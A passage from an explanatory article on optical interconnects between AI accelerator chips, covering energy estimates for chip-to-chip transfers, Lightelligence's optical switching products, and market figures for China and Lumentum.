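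With optical interconnects, chips do the arithmetic digitally and send the results to each other as pulses of light in a fibre. The receiver only has to distinguish a few levels of brightness, often two or four, whereas reading an optical multiplier with 8-bit outputs means distinguishing 256. Digital circuits can also detect and correct errors, so noise does not build up from one layer of a neural network to the next.

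Good links are worth more to a builder with older chips, which needs more of them for the same speed. Suppose that 49 TPUs, enough to match the peak speed of one Nvidia B200, share the transformer layer with 201 million weights described earlier. In a common arrangement, each chip computes a partial result for each of 4,096 numbers, and the chips have to add these results together twice per layer. Passing the sums around a ring and then distributing the totals takes 2 × 48 × 4,096 transfers each time. With 16-bit numbers, the traffic per token is

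2 × 2 × 48 × 4,096 × 16 bits = 12.6 million bits

At an illustrative 10 picojoules per bit, the transfers between chips take 126 microjoules. The layer's MACs take 175 microjoules at the complete TPU's 0.87 picojoules each. Lightelligence claims that its links are 5.4 times as energy-efficient as conventional technology. If so, the transfers would take 23 microjoules, and the total for transfers and MACs would fall by about a third. A single B200 would not need these transfers.

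High-speed signals weaken quickly as they travel through copper wires, so designers convert them to light closer to the processor. In Lightelligence's next generation, near-packaged optics shorten the electrical path from over a metre to about ten centimetres. Co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts in the same package as the processor, shorten it to millimetres.

Lightelligence's LightSphere X system also uses light for switching. A conventional switch turns incoming light into electrical signals, chooses a route and converts the signals back. LightSphere X keeps the signals as light between ports, which avoids the conversions and replaces an expensive electronic switch chip. Mature processes can produce the photonic switches, so a builder limited to 28 nm could need one fewer advanced chip. But an optical circuit switch has to set up a path in advance, while an electronic switch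 can route every packet separately.

These products are in commercial use. By August 2026, LightSphere X was connecting a cluster of several thousand GPUs. In late 2025, a Chinese communications-equipment supplier and an AI chip developer ordered about 10,200 of its switching modules for 87.3 million yuan, or roughly 8,600 yuan each. Several of the companies planning further purchases are publicly listed Chinese AI chip firms, which would use photonics to extend their digital products.

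Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 follows the same approach, linking 384 Ascend accelerators optically. In 2025, Huawei had 98.4 percent of China's market for optical links inside such tightly connected systems, and Lightelligence had 1.4 percent, according to Caixin's *Optical Interconnect Maker Lightelligence Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Frost & Sullivan valued that market at 5.7 billion yuan, about 90 times the size of China's optical computing market.

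Demand is growing elsewhere too. The American optical-parts maker Lumentum more than doubled its revenue year on year to $1.006 billion in the quarter to June 2026 (Semiconductor Today, *Lumentum's quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*, 2026). Its chief executive attributed the growth to data centres turning to optical links.

A builder limited to 28 nm that wants to connect its chips optically still needs a photonic process, lasers, fibres and careful packaging. But it can develop these separately from its accelerators and start with copper links. If the optical parts are late or their yields are poor, the digital chips still work, whereas a photonic accelerator cannot compute without its optical parts.
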